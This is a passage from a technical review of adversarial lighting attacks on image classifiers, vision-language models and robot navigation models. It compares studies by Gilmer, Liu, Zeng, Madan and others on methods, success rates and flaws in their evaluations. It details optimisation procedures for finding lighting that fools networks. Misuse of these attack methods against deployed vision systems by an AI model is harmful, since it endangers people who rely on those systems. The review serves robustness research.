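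Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker starts with a random image from the data and must stay within a pixel norm-ball around it. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

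Papers often justify pixel limits by describing an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars miss it. In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

The pixel norm-ball began as a toy problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose it because it was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The solutions mostly did not carry over. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its pixel limit of 0.3. When they ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving every digit readable, the defended network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle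 also fooled the network, with a median of six attempts before the first error.

All this supports Liu and colleagues' criticism of measuring robustness in pixels. It gives less support to their proposal to use physical parameters, because Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from a real system and a plausible attacker, then writing the rules to fit. Liu and colleagues keep most of the standard setup, with a given starting image, a small perturbation budget, and a search for the worst case within it, but change the units of the budget. Their paper doesn't identify an attacker who wants to fool a classifier and can control the lighting.

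A better link between the two papers is that Gilmer and colleagues describe the changes that preserve an image's content as a largely unexplored space, which includes a change of light that leaves a T-shirt recognisable. Their co-author Goodfellow also gave a separate view in that paper, arguing that for security, the volume of a model's errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. An experiment on lighting can measure these three properties.

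### How well the lighting attack worked

Liu and colleagues collected 75 detailed, textured 3D models from two online shops and rendered each one from sixteen directions and at two fields of view. They kept only the renders labelled correctly by ResNet-101, a widely used network that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also avoided labels with near-synonyms, so that swapping one for another would not count as a successful attack.

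Liu and colleagues report in the first version of the paper that the attack always succeeded when the lighting coefficients had no limit on their size. In one case, the network classified a street sign as a "water tower" at 48% confidence, with "street sign" second at 18%. Their conference poster shows a pair of boots that the network labels correctly from three angles with at least 98% confidence. Under one optimised light, its top answers are wrong from all three angles, with low confidence for two ("bottle" at 15% and "cannon" at 20%) and high confidence for the third ("sleeping bag" at 98%).

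A perfect success rate means little when the attacker has no limit, because any classifier would fail in the dark. When Liu and colleagues later used the attack to produce training images, they stopped it after 30 steps to avoid extreme results "such as turning the lights off".

The more informative experiment held each coefficient within 0.1 of its starting value. Over 10,000 cases, optimised lighting fooled the classifier 61.0% of the time and random lighting 9.1%, according to a table in the first version of the paper. Gilmer and colleagues warn of evaluations in which a stronger attacker appears to do worse than a weaker one, a sign that the search got stuck. The results here are at least in a sensible order, with the unlimited attack succeeding more often than the limited one, and the limited one almost seven times as often as random lighting.

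In Liu and colleagues' pixel formula, an attacker who shifts every lighting coefficient by the full 0.1 allowed can change a patch of albedo 0.6 by between 0.15 and a little over 0.2, depending on which way the patch faces. That is at least five times what a pixel limit of 0.03 would allow. The attacker can also shift red, green and blue separately, which tints the object. The 61.0% success rate is therefore for a fairly visible change of light, and it should not be compared with success rates for unnoticeable pixel noise.

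The same formula suggests that the random baseline may be too weak. If the random lights had coefficients spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, they would typically change that patch by about 0.05, a third or less of the maximum, whereas an optimised light can set every useful coefficient to its limit. Part of the gap between 61.0% and 9.1% could therefore come from the size of the change rather than its direction. A fairer control would randomly set each coefficient to either −0.1 or 0.1, for a typical change of about 0.09. This would probably raise the 9.1%, but it seems very unlikely to close a gap of 52 percentage points.

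The 10,000 cases are drawn from 75 objects, so they are not independent trials. If a few objects were very easy to attack, all their views and backgrounds would raise the average.

### Other networks and other viewpoints

To see whether models shared the errors, Liu and colleagues took 5,000 successful attacks on ResNet and tried them on four networks not used in the attack. To see whether the errors persisted across viewpoints, they took 500 correctly classified views of a shape, optimised a light on one or five of them, and tested it on all the views. They also ran both tests on altered mesh shapes.

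| Test | Optimised light | Altered mesh shape |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| VGG | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| DenseNet | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| Other views, after optimising on one | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Other views, after optimising on five | 64.2% | 3.6% |

The viewpoint results are more striking. Altered shapes hardly work from new angles, because a dent that fools the classifier from the front is often hidden from the side. Lighting affects the whole object, and optimising it on five views, 1% of the total, made the classifier mislabel nearly two thirds of all the views. This is an advantage for an attacker, since a camera on a moving car records an object from many angles.

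The transfer between networks is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues chose scenes that ResNet classified correctly, and they give no error rates for the other four networks on the unaltered renders. AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the group, may already have misclassified some of them. Liu and colleagues also mention no limit on the light in either test, so these figures should be compared with the unlimited attack's 100% success rate, not the 61.0%.

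A light that fools five networks from hundreds of angles might exploit a weakness that the networks share, but a less flattering possible explanation for both results is that the light simply makes objects hard to see. Liu and colleagues don't report running the same tests with random lights of equal strength or showing the pictures to people, either of which could help separate the two explanations.

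All five networks date from 2012 to 2017, and the percentages apply only to that generation. Later papers study the same question in vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) attacks these models by changing the illumination of an image, and *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) uses light that someone could set up in a real place.

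### Smooth light can still be strange

A limit on physical parameters is attractive because it should keep the attacker's images realistic. Leaving out high frequencies in the lighting does little to achieve this for a matte object, which blurs them anyway. Liu and colleagues cite the 1% error that Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan found with nine coefficients, but that result would also hold for lighting that never occurs in the real world.

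Real light isn't especially smooth either. Dror and colleagues analysed 104 illumination maps, 95 of them made around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology campus. In a typical map, most directions are fairly dim and a few are extremely bright, and small sources such as the sun or a lamp can dominate the frequency spectrum. The maps also share regularities unrelated to smoothness, such as the tendency of light to get stronger with height above the horizon.

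Lighting that contains only low frequencies can still be unlike anything found in ordinary life. A green glow from the floor and a magenta one from the ceiling need only the first four spherical harmonic coefficients in each colour channel. The resulting lighting is smooth, but people would rarely see it outside a nightclub. Dror and colleagues give another example of unnatural lighting, the photographic negative of a metal ball. A photographer could arrange lamps and dark surfaces to produce exactly that picture, but the arrangement would not occur in ordinary life, and people shown the negative don't take it for a metal ball.

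The limited attack stays near realistic light because it starts from a measured environment and may change each coefficient by at most 0.1. But how much it can change the light depends on direction. Band 1 has one coefficient for each of the $x$, $y$ and $z$ axes, so the attacker can strengthen light from a diagonal direction by $0.1\sqrt3$, or 0.173, but light from along an axis by only 0.1. Turning the object and camera together relative to those axes would therefore change which attacks are allowed, although nothing physical has changed. Limiting the combined length of the three changes would remove this dependence on the axes. Even with physical parameters, someone still has to choose how to measure a change in light and how large a change counts as small.

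Liu and colleagues partly answer this for outdoor scenes with their three-parameter daylight attack, but they don't report its success rate. That rate would be especially useful because it would show how much of the 61.0% depends on lighting that no weather produces.

*When Lighting Deceives* replaces the formula with a learned model. The attack varies a description of the lighting and passes it to IC-Light, an image generator that relights pictures and whose training is meant to keep the results plausible. Plausibility therefore depends on what a second neural network has learned about light. The paper also treats IC-Light as non-differentiable, which may rule out the gradient steps that made Liu and colleagues' attack fast.

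### Whether people still recognise the object

The small distance in a pixel norm-ball is supposed to guarantee that a person would still give the image its original label. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as label propagation, where an image close enough to a labelled one inherits its label. A parametric norm-ball appears to offer a stronger guarantee, because the object in the scene stays the same, as a T-shirt mesh does under any light.

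Changing the lighting doesn't change what an object is, but it can make the object impossible to recognize from the picture. With the light off, a T-shirt is still a T-shirt, but the picture is black. A classifier that labels this picture "miniskirt" is counted as wrong, even though a better classifier could not have avoided the error.

In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues reply that people recognise things in very different light, and that a classifier should too. Dror and colleagues support this for everyday conditions, but add that human perception becomes much less reliable when the light is unusual. Their evidence for the failures mostly concerns materials. They photographed one white plastic scoop under two kinds of light, and it looks glossy in one picture and matte in the other, although its shape is easy to recognise in both. This slightly favours Liu and colleagues,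 since ImageNet's labels mostly name kinds of object. Gilmer and colleagues list "adversarial lighting conditions, smoke, or mirrors" among the things that deceive people.

Researchers could easily settle this by showing people the 6,100 or so pictures that fooled the network within the 0.1 limit and counting how many they name correctly. *MeshAdv* (2019), a paper on attacks that alter mesh shape, includes user studies of human perception, but Liu and colleagues report none. The examples they print are easy to recognise, and most of the others within the 0.1 limit probably are too, but there is no good reason to assume this for the unlimited attacks.

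### Who could set the light

An attacker would have to surround the object with lamps to produce an optimised light exactly. Liu and colleagues did not achieve this in their laboratory, where a projector lit the test oranges from only a fixed range of directions.

Lamps can also only add light, a restriction that the norm-ball does not impose. An attacker who wants less light from some direction has to put up a screen. The band 0 coefficient measures the total light from all directions, so any added lamp raises it. Only half of the permitted changes raise it in a given colour, and only an eighth raise it in all three. Raising a band 1 coefficient by 0.1 with lamps alone means raising the band 0 coefficient by at least 0.058. The 61.0% success rate therefore includes many attacks that could not be carried out with lamps alone, and the success rate for additive light alone is unknown.

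Liu and colleagues could fairly answer that their case doesn't depend on an attacker, because they also want classifiers that withstand natural changes in light, such as those caused by the sun and the weather. But if nobody is choosing the light, the worst case within a limit is a strange thing to measure. The relevant quantities are then how often such light occurs and how often the classifier fails when it does. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation of this sort for pixel attacks, in which one defended network beats an undefended one only if an attacker is present at least 7.1% of the time. A similar calculation for lighting would need the frequency of difficult light where the classifier is used, which a norm-ball does not provide.

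An attacker would have easier options than computing adversarial lighting with a renderer. Random lights within the limit fooled the network in 9.1% of cases, so someone who kept trying new combinations of object and light would need about eleven attempts on average, with no renderer and no access to the network. Gilmer and colleagues mention a clear spray, sold to drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras, that is meant to make a number plate overexpose in photographs. The spray changes how the plate reflects light, and if it works, neither the software nor a police officer reviewing the picture can read the plate.

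## The view that light and material alone are weak levers

Zeng and colleagues' work, published a year before the paper on parametric norm-balls, gives less reason to expect lighting attacks to succeed. They attacked the same images by changing surface normals, lighting and material separately, and tried to keep the changes too small to notice. Changing the normals fooled the classifier almost nine times in ten, while changing the lighting worked in fewer than a third of cases and changing the material in fewer than a fifth.

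### A renderer with three inputs

Their differentiable renderer comes from Liu, Ceylan and colleagues (2017), in *Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network*, who wanted to change the material of an object in a photograph, for example to make a fabric sofa shinier. (This is a different Liu from the one behind the parametric norm-ball.) Their full system has three trained modules that guess an object's normals, lighting and material from a single image. The part that draws the picture has nothing to train. It is a fixed formula, and its designers worked out the derivatives by hand:

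$$I_p=\sum_{i=1}^{8192} f(\omega_i,\omega_p,m)\,L(\omega_i)\,\max(0,\,n_p\cdot\omega_i)\,\Delta\omega_i$$

This is the rendering equation with a sum in place of the integral, and the renderer evaluates it once for each colour. Here $\omega_p$ is the direction from the surface behind pixel $p$ to the camera, and $\Delta\omega_i$ is the size of the patch of surroundings that direction $\omega_i$ stands for. The attacker can change three inputs:

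- The normal map $n$ is a grid the size of the picture that holds the direction of the surface behind each pixel. Zeng and colleagues write each direction as two angles, so a picture of 448 × 448 pixels has about 401,000 of these numbers.
- The environment map $L$ is a grid of 64 × 128 cells, each holding the strength of the light from one of 8,192 directions.
- The material $m$ is a list of 108 numbers that determines the BRDF.

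The BRDF itself is a sum of three lobes,

$$f=\sum_{s=1}^{3}\left(e^{\,a_s\,(h\cdot n_p)^{b_s}}-1\right)$$

where $h$ is the direction halfway between the light and the camera. The number $a_s$ sets the height of a lobe and $b_s$ its width. If $b_s$ is zero, the lobe is equally high everywhere, as on a matte surface, and if $b_s$ is large, the lobe is a tight highlight. Both numbers vary with the angle between the light and $h$, along a curve that takes six numbers to describe. Three lobes, two numbers per lobe, six numbers per curve and three colours make 108.

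Liu, Ceylan and colleagues leave out light that bounces between surfaces, and their formula has no term for cast shadows. But the formula can handle gloss, which the spherical-harmonic renderer can't, and gloss makes normals a powerful target. For a lobe with $a=1$ and $b=100$, tilting the surface five degrees away from the centre of the highlight cuts the lobe's value from 1.72 to 0.98, a drop of 43%. On the matte patch that responded most to tilting in the earlier worked example, the same tilt changed the pixel by only 5%.

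### Small steps in the direction of the sign

In each round, Zeng and colleagues use only the sign of each derivative and change every attacked value by the same fixed step, in whichever direction lowers the correct label's probability. This is an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The step is 0.003 for light and material, 0.004 for normals, and 0.002 for the pixel attack they ran for comparison. An attack ends when the label changes or after 120 rounds.

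After each round, the program applies the cut-off of 18 levels, about 7% of the full range, to the rendered picture. A picture with cuts no longer matches any setting of the scene, so Zeng and colleagues kept the steps small to make cuts rare. In attacks on ResNet-34, the program cut an average of only 6.3 of 200,704 pixels when attacking normals, 1.6 when attacking light and none when attacking material.

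Zeng and colleagues take these counts to mean that the cuts contributed little to the attack. The counts also imply that the limit of 18 levels wasn't why attacks on light and material failed, since the failed attacks used up their 120 rounds with almost every pixel still inside the limit.

Fixed steps are also an odd way to change natural light, which comes mostly from a few very bright directions. In 120 steps of 0.003, a cell of the environment map can change by 0.36, or by roughly nine times that if the optimiser's momentum builds up in one direction. That can change the brightness of a dark corner many times over, but it would barely dim a lamp stored at a value of several hundred. The search might therefore never reach a simple physical change such as turning that lamp down by a fifth.

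### The test on 233 pictures

The objects came from ShapeNet, a large public collection of 3D models. For each category, Zeng and colleagues rendered 125 models from four viewpoints for training and another 50 for testing. AlexNet labelled 73.59% of the test pictures correctly, and ResNet-34 labelled 79.35% correctly. From each category they then took the five correctly labelled pictures on which ResNet-34 was most confident. They dropped 22 that AlexNet got wrong, leaving 233.

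To measure how much an attack changed a picture, they used a quantity they call perceptibility. It is the root mean square, over all pixels, of the length of the colour change:

$$p=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta y_i\|^2}$$

Here $\Delta y_i$ is the change in pixel $i$'s red, green and blue values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 1% of full brightness in all three colours would give $p=0.0173$. The table gives $p$ in thousandths.

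| Attacked quantity | AlexNet fooled | $p$ | ResNet-34 fooled | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% (233) | 5.7 | 99.57% (232) | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% (208) | 10.8 | 88.41% (206) | 9.3 |
| Illumination | 29.61% (69) | 25.8 | 14.16% (33) | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88% (44) | 25.8 | 3.43% (8) | 55.2 |
| Normals, light and material together | 94.42% (220) | 18.1 | 94.85% (221) | 16.4 |

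Attacks on light and material fooled the networks less often than attacks on normals, and had to change the picture more to succeed. A successful lighting attack changed it about five times as much as a pixel attack and two to three times as much as an attack on normals. The changes were still small; the largest in the table, for material on ResNet-34, equals a shift of about 3% of full brightness across the whole picture. The experiment therefore shows how often a slight change of light is enough to fool a network, but provides little evidence about larger changes.

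Adding light and material to an attack on surface normals fooled AlexNet on only 12 more pictures and ResNet-34 on 15 more, while the average change to the picture rose by about 70%. The sign rule probably explains some of that increase, since it moves every light and material parameter by a full step, even those that hardly affect the label.

Zeng and colleagues chose the pictures that ResNet-34 classified most confidently, which should be the hardest ones to make it misclassify. They did not select by AlexNet's confidence, so the choice of pictures, rather than greater robustness in ResNet-34, may explain part of why light fooled ResNet-34 on only 14% of pictures but AlexNet on 30%. The results also lack a random baseline, so AlexNet might have misclassified some of the 69 pictures on which light fooled it after any change of the same size.

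### Questions about simple scenes

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on visual question answering, where a network receives a picture and a written question about it. They used CLEVR, which generates scenes of simple coloured objects, with questions such as how many objects of a given kind there are. They attacked a published network that turns each question into a small program and runs it on the picture. They did not retrain it, and they tested it on 100 randomly chosen pictures for which it had answered every question correctly.

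| Attacked quantity | Answers changed from right to wrong | $p$ (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.33% | 2.1 |
| Surface normals | 83.67% | 6.8 |
| Illumination | 48.67% | 9.5 |
| Material | 8.33% | 12.3 |
| Normals, light and material together | 90.67% | 8.8 |

The order is the same, but light is much more effective here. It overturned nearly half of the answers with changes less than half as large as those in the ShapeNet test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that light is weak in general. Choosing the pictures at random probably helped the attacker, because it included questions that the network had only barely answered correctly. Some of the errors are absurd, such as the answer "no" to a question about an object's shape after one attack.

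Attacks on material did no better on CLEVR questions about whether an object is metal or rubber than on other questions, although they should do well on those. Zeng and colleagues explain that their limit on visible change prevents the material from changing much. Yet in the ShapeNet test on ResNet-34, the limit never affected any pixel during the material attacks. If CLEVR was similar, the material changed little mainly because the search was short, not because of the limit.

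### One number per pixel, or one for the whole object

Zeng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much of the image each parameter affects. A normal map has an entry for every pixel, and changing one entry alters the image only at that pixel. Light and material parameters apply to the whole scene or object, so changing one alters many pixels together.

Let $g_i$ be the effect on the loss of brightening pixel $i$ by one small unit. An attacker who can choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel gains $\sum_i|g_i|$, while one who must change all the pixels equally gains only $\left|\sum_i g_i\right|$. Suppose the object covers 10,000 pixels, and each $g_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The first attacker gains 10,000 and the second gains about 80 on average, less than 1% as much.

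Lighting has about nine useful controls per colour on a matte object, and under the same random assumption they raise the figure to about 3%. To first order, a lighting attack would then need to change the picture more than thirty times as much as a pixel attack does. In Zeng and colleagues' successful cases, the actual ratio was about five. That average leaves out the cases where lighting failed, so it probably understates the change needed, and lighting can alter the appearance of glossy objects in more ways. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a network's sensitivities aren't random from pixel to pixel. Networks seem to respond to broad, smooth changes in brightness more than the simple argument predicts.

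The explanation fits the results, but it doesn't separate the effect of acting locally from the effect of having more parameters. Normals act locally, but there are also about fifty times as many of them as directions in the environment map, and thousands of times as many as material parameters. An attack that could only bend the surface smoothly, using about a hundred controls, would help separate the two effects. It would also address a problem with the winning attack, whose pixel-by-pixel changes can produce a normal map that doesn't match any possible surface.

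The low figure for material applies only to a change that covers the whole object, not to repainting it spot by spot.

### Blender, without gradients

For the other half of the experiments, Zeng and colleagues used Blender and the method of trial changes. They adjusted 14 numbers: five for the strength of the general light and the strength and position of a point light, and nine for the object's colour, position and rotation. Instead of a cut-off, they added a term to the loss function that penalised larger changes in the picture.

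The test used the two most confidently labelled pictures from each of 51 categories, 102 in all. The physical attack fooled AlexNet on 14 of them and ResNet-34 on 6, whereas changing pixels fooled AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102. On CLEVR, 22 of 100 physical attacks succeeded.

These numbers don't measure the effect of light alone, because the attack changed all 14 parameters at once. In an example from Zeng and colleagues' conference talk, the classifier labels a cap a "helmet" after the attack rotates it by about half a degree, moves it by 0.002 units, shifts its red value by 0.091 and lowers a light setting by 0.3. On CLEVR, many of the attacks worked mainly by changing the colour of the object the question was about. Zeng and colleagues checked that these colour shifts were too small to make the original answer wrong.

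One experiment separated the effects of changes to light, rotation, position and colour by applying them to a few pictures in all sixteen combinations. In one case the effects roughly added up. In another, rotation did almost nothing alone but caused a further drop of 26% once the colour had also changed. A change in light that has little effect alone could therefore still matter in combination with another change, and a light-only success rate would not show this.

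The comparison between networks is also unfair here, because attacks on AlexNet could run for 500 steps and those on ResNet-34 for only 200. The step limit made a large difference on CLEVR, where the pixel attack succeeded in 66 cases after 500 steps and in 93 after 1,200. Zeng and colleagues stopped the physical attacks at 500 steps because of the computation required.

### Rebuilding pixel noise from physical causes

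Zeng and colleagues also ran the problem in the other direction. They first fooled a network by altering pixels, then searched for normals, lighting and material that would produce the same altered picture. If $Y+\Delta Y$ is the altered picture and $r$ the renderer, the search looks for a change $\Delta X$ to the scene that makes

$$\|Y+\Delta Y-r(X+\Delta X)\|_1$$

as small as possible, where the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute differences over all pixels. They tried three step sizes with two optimisers. For AlexNet the distance hardly fell, and the wrong label survived in only eight cases. In most of the others the network went back to the right answer. The talk gives the failure rate as 97%.

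People who hold this view conclude that ordinary pixel attacks are physically inauthentic, meaning that no plausible change to the scene would produce them. They also infer that a system could defend against these attacks by fitting a physical scene to a suspicious picture, rendering that scene and classifying the result, because this process would remove the noise.

The first conclusion is probably right for most pixel noise. A surface normal is described by two angles and a pixel by three colour values, so changing the normals can't reproduce arbitrary noise. On a grey matte object under white light, for example, tilting the surface makes a pixel lighter or darker but never redder. But the conclusion depends on excluding changes to albedo, since repainting the object point by point could reproduce most of the noise on it. Zeng and colleagues exclude this as unrealistic, but attackers who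 print patterns onto objects do something close to it.

The defence has much weaker support. The search began at the original scene, which the network already labelled correctly, and the distance stayed "mostly constant". A search that barely moves from that starting point will almost always return the right label. By tilting surface normals, it should at least have been able to match some of the noise's light and dark pattern, so the failure seems partly due to the optimiser getting stuck.

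A real defender would have only the suspicious picture and would have to work out the scene from it. Liu, Ceylan and colleagues trained their three modules for this task, which they call ill-posed because different combinations of shape, light and material can produce the same picture. They trained on just four kinds of object (cars, chairs, sofas and monitors), and their system sometimes mistook effects of light for features of the surface. They also tried refining the guesses by optimisation through the same rendering formula. This cut the squared error of the edited pictures from 805 to 531 when it started from their own system's guesses. When it started from the guesses of three separately trained networks, the search settled in a bad local minimum and the error rose from 887 to 1,274. A defence built this way would also add trained networks that an attacker could try to fool.

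Reconstruction would also do nothing against an attack on the scene itself. If changes to the lighting or surface normals fooled the network, a perfect reconstruction would reproduce the image that fooled it.

### How much a failed search proves

Liu and colleagues, who reached 61.0% with light alone under a different limit, object that a learned renderer is biased and gives inaccurate derivatives. This is true of some learned renderers, but the objection mostly doesn't apply here. The trained modules of Liu, Ceylan and colleagues estimate scenes from photographs, so an attack that starts from a known scene doesn't need them and can use the fixed formula alone.

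Poor realism is a fairer complaint, but Liu and colleagues are in a weak position to make it, because their spherical-harmonic renderer has the same gaps and also lacks gloss.

Their objection about speed, 12 minutes per attack against a few seconds, is more damaging than it looks because every low figure for light and material comes from a search with a cap on its length. A slow attack isn't necessarily weak, but it makes long searches take a lot of time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in their supplementary material that "a more powerful optimizer" could find more adversarial examples in the physical world. Their curves show the attacks on light and material progressing most slowly, so a cap of 120 rounds would hurt those attacks most.

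The success rates of 29.61% and 14.16% are best read as minimums for these pictures, because a failed attack shows only that this search didn't find a light that fools the network. The ranking is more secure because all the attacks had the same number of rounds and their changes to the picture can be compared on a common scale, although the step sizes for light and for angles can't. Successful lighting attacks changed the picture more than twice as much as successful attacks on normals, which is good evidence that light is a less efficient way to fool a network with a small change.

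Zeng and colleagues end their talk by calling physical attacks a more serious threat than pixel attacks, because physical ones would be much easier to carry out. Their own examples make them look harder than that. In one, a cap turned by half a degree, and they suggest reproducing such changes with a finely controlled robot.

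## The view that ordinary lighting variation already causes errors

Liu et al. and Zeng et al. both treat a failure under changed light as something an attacker has to search for. Other researchers find failures with less effort, by drawing lights at random or by a simple search that doesn't differentiate the renderer. If such failures are common, differentiating the renderer only saves time, and anyone who relies on a classifier has a problem even when nobody is attacking it. Madan, Li et al. (2021) come closest to making this case in full, in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*.

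### Training and testing under the same light

The network that Liu and colleagues fooled was trained on photographs, but they tested it on renderings under light that may never occur anywhere. Its errors could be due to this mismatch, since networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data. The usual remedy is to collect more varied data. To rule out this explanation, Madan and colleagues trained networks on rendered images and tested them on new images made in exactly the same way.

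They took 40 ShapeNet models from each of 11 categories and rendered each model 1,000 times, for 440,000 pictures in all. Every object has the same plain white material and the background never changes, so only shape can give away the category. Each scene has one to four lamps. A lamp is a glowing rectangle that takes 11 numbers to describe:

- three for its position, between 1 and 8 units from the centre in any direction
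- three for the point it faces
- two for its width and height, each between 0.1 and 5 units
- three for the strength of its red, green and blue light, each between 0 and 1

Describing the camera takes another 10 numbers, for a total of 54 in a scene with four lamps. Madan and colleagues sampled evenly within these ranges, so no allowed colour or direction of light was rare in training.

On new pictures of the same objects, a standard ResNet was right 75% of the time. The best network reached 82%, and a vision transformer (a newer design) only 58%. The networks therefore misclassified 18% to 42% of these random scenes, without any search for scenes that would fool them. Lighting did not cause all of these errors, because the camera changed too, and a white chair seen from below under one blue lamp may also be hard for people to recognize.

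Errors inside the training distribution rule out some easy remedies. A filter that rejects unfamiliar pictures won't catch them, since the pictures that cause them are as familiar as any others. More data of the same kind may not help much either. In a later version of the paper, Madan and colleagues tried a toy problem with two groups of points. Every coordinate lay between −10 and 10 in one group and between 20 and 40 in the other, so the groups should be trivial to tell apart. They still found errors inside the groups when the points had as few as five coordinates. The networks became robust only with extremely large training sets, and the size needed grew exponentially with the number of coordinates. Pictures of chairs are very different from these points, but if the same pattern holds, a scene with 54 parameters could need an extremely large training set.

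### Searching by evolution

To find errors close to a correctly classified picture, Madan and colleagues used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which improves a population of guesses by trial and selection. Their version for light works like this:

1. Take the lamp settings of the correctly classified picture as the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of possible settings.
2. Draw a batch of candidates from the cloud, render each one and run the classifier on it.
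3. If the classifier gets any candidate wrong, stop.
4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, and keep those with the lowest.
5. Move the centre of the cloud towards these survivors and reshape the cloud to fit them. If they all have a lower and redder lamp, for example, the next cloud stretches in that direction.
6. Repeat from step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

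The search needs only the classifier's output probabilities, even though derivatives were available. The renderer was Redner, which is differentiable, and one of its creators was among the paper's authors. The paper reports that gradient descent struggled to find errors in these scenes and attributes this to the small number of parameters. With few directions to move in, gradient descent is more likely to get stuck in a local minimum. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (2023) identifies another obstacle: the loss can jump as light and camera parameters change. Its method alternates random sampling with gradient steps, so derivatives can still speed up the search.

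The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures for which the search found an error, and the average size of the change as a percentage of the parameters' range. The accuracy column comes from the first version of the paper and the other columns from a later one.

| Network | Accuracy on random scenes | Fooled by light | Change in light | Fooled by camera | Change in camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
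| ResNet18 | 75% | 42% | 6.5% | 71% | 1.8% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 36% | 5.4% | 58% | 1.8% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 40% | 7.0% | 45% | 2.3% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 25% | 6.7% | 53% | 2.2% |
| ViT | 58% | 65% | 4.6% | 85% | 1.3% |
| DeiT | 63% | 51% | 4.5% | 85% | 1.3% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 55% | 4.5% | 86% | 1.2% |

Changing the lighting fooled every network less often than changing the camera did, and it required a larger change. The differences between networks are less certain because the rates come from only 20 pictures, with ten repeats. If repeats on the same picture mostly agree, a rate of 42% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The first version of the paper reported a rate of 33% for lighting.

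The three transformers, which made the most mistakes on random scenes, were also the easiest to fool, as one would expect if the search mostly finds ordinary errors. Madan and colleagues found errors scattered across the whole range of scenes, with no obvious clusters. If a quarter of all scenes fail and the failures are spread this widely, many correctly classified images will be close to one that fails. In that case, the 42% mostly reflects the same errors that hold accuracy to 75%, rather than a new weakness, which fits the argument about reliability.

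The results don't include a count of how many searches succeeded in their first round, which samples at random near the starting picture before any selection. Evolution added little if most of the successes came in that round, but if most came later, classifier errors are harder to find by chance than the headline result suggests.

Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) keep the figures of 71% for the camera and 42% for light in the published version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, and say that the findings extend to natural images. Their ImageNet search moved only the camera, using a network that generates new views of a photograph, so it adds no evidence about light.

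### Light in larger simulation tests

Several tools now test vision models in simulated scenes where the experimenter controls everything, but their results mostly don't show the effect of light directly.

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, built such a tool around Blender and say they are interested in "average-case" robustness. They placed 3D models of 16 kinds of object in 20 environment maps, at random positions, angles and sizes, and tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. Its average accuracy on a map called "gray pier" was a fifth of that on "factory yard". When they put a coffee mug in 408 maps, the classifier did best among skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities.

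Leclerc and colleagues attribute the pattern to clutter, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the backdrop rose. The even light outdoors could also explain it, since each map supplied both the light and the backdrop. Lighting the mug with one map and showing another behind it would separate the two effects. Their software can also imitate different times of day, but they show this only as an example of what users could add and report no error rates for it. When they rebuilt rendered scenes in a real studio, the classifier's correctness matched its correctness in simulation 85% of the time, but those scenes varied the object's pose and position under a single lighting set-up. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) uses 27 lighting environments, from dark to overexposed, to add variety to tests of other factors, such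 as pose and occlusion.

Most of the newest tests involve models that control robots from camera images. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark that changes the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. According to *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), an existing system succeeded in 76.5% of the paper's tests with changed lighting, and adding a new method raised this to 94.1%. These percentages match 13 and 16 successes out of 17, so the difference is probably three trials.

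In a test in *M-WAM* (2026), multiplying the brightness of the camera image by 0.3 lowered competing robot models' success rates by 7 to 12 percentage points. Raising the camera by five centimetres lowered them by 39 to 57 points, so viewpoint again had a larger effect than light. But scaling the image's brightness is roughly equivalent to dimming every lamp together, which leaves out changes of colour, direction and shadow.

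*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It reports success rates of 90% to 100% on two basic tasks under varying shadows, colour temperature and light intensity, the last changed by a factor of 500. The robot models it evaluates learned from real-world data and not from the simulator, so familiarity with the simulator can't explain the result. The models are far from reliable in general (the best completed 28% of the benchmark's 120 tasks), but lighting doesn't seem to be what makes them fail, at least on easy tasks.

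### A lamp against a navigating robot

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, compared random lighting with lighting chosen by a search. They tested SPOC and FLaRe, two models that follow written instructions to steer a simulated robot through a house. The robot has to find an object, fetch one, or visit every room. The attacker controls only the intensity of one global light.

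In the static attack the intensity stays constant for a whole episode. The attacker runs the episode twice, once with slightly brighter light and once with slightly dimmer light. If the robot fails in either run, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise each run gets a score,

$$\mathcal J=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\,\|p_t-G\|$$

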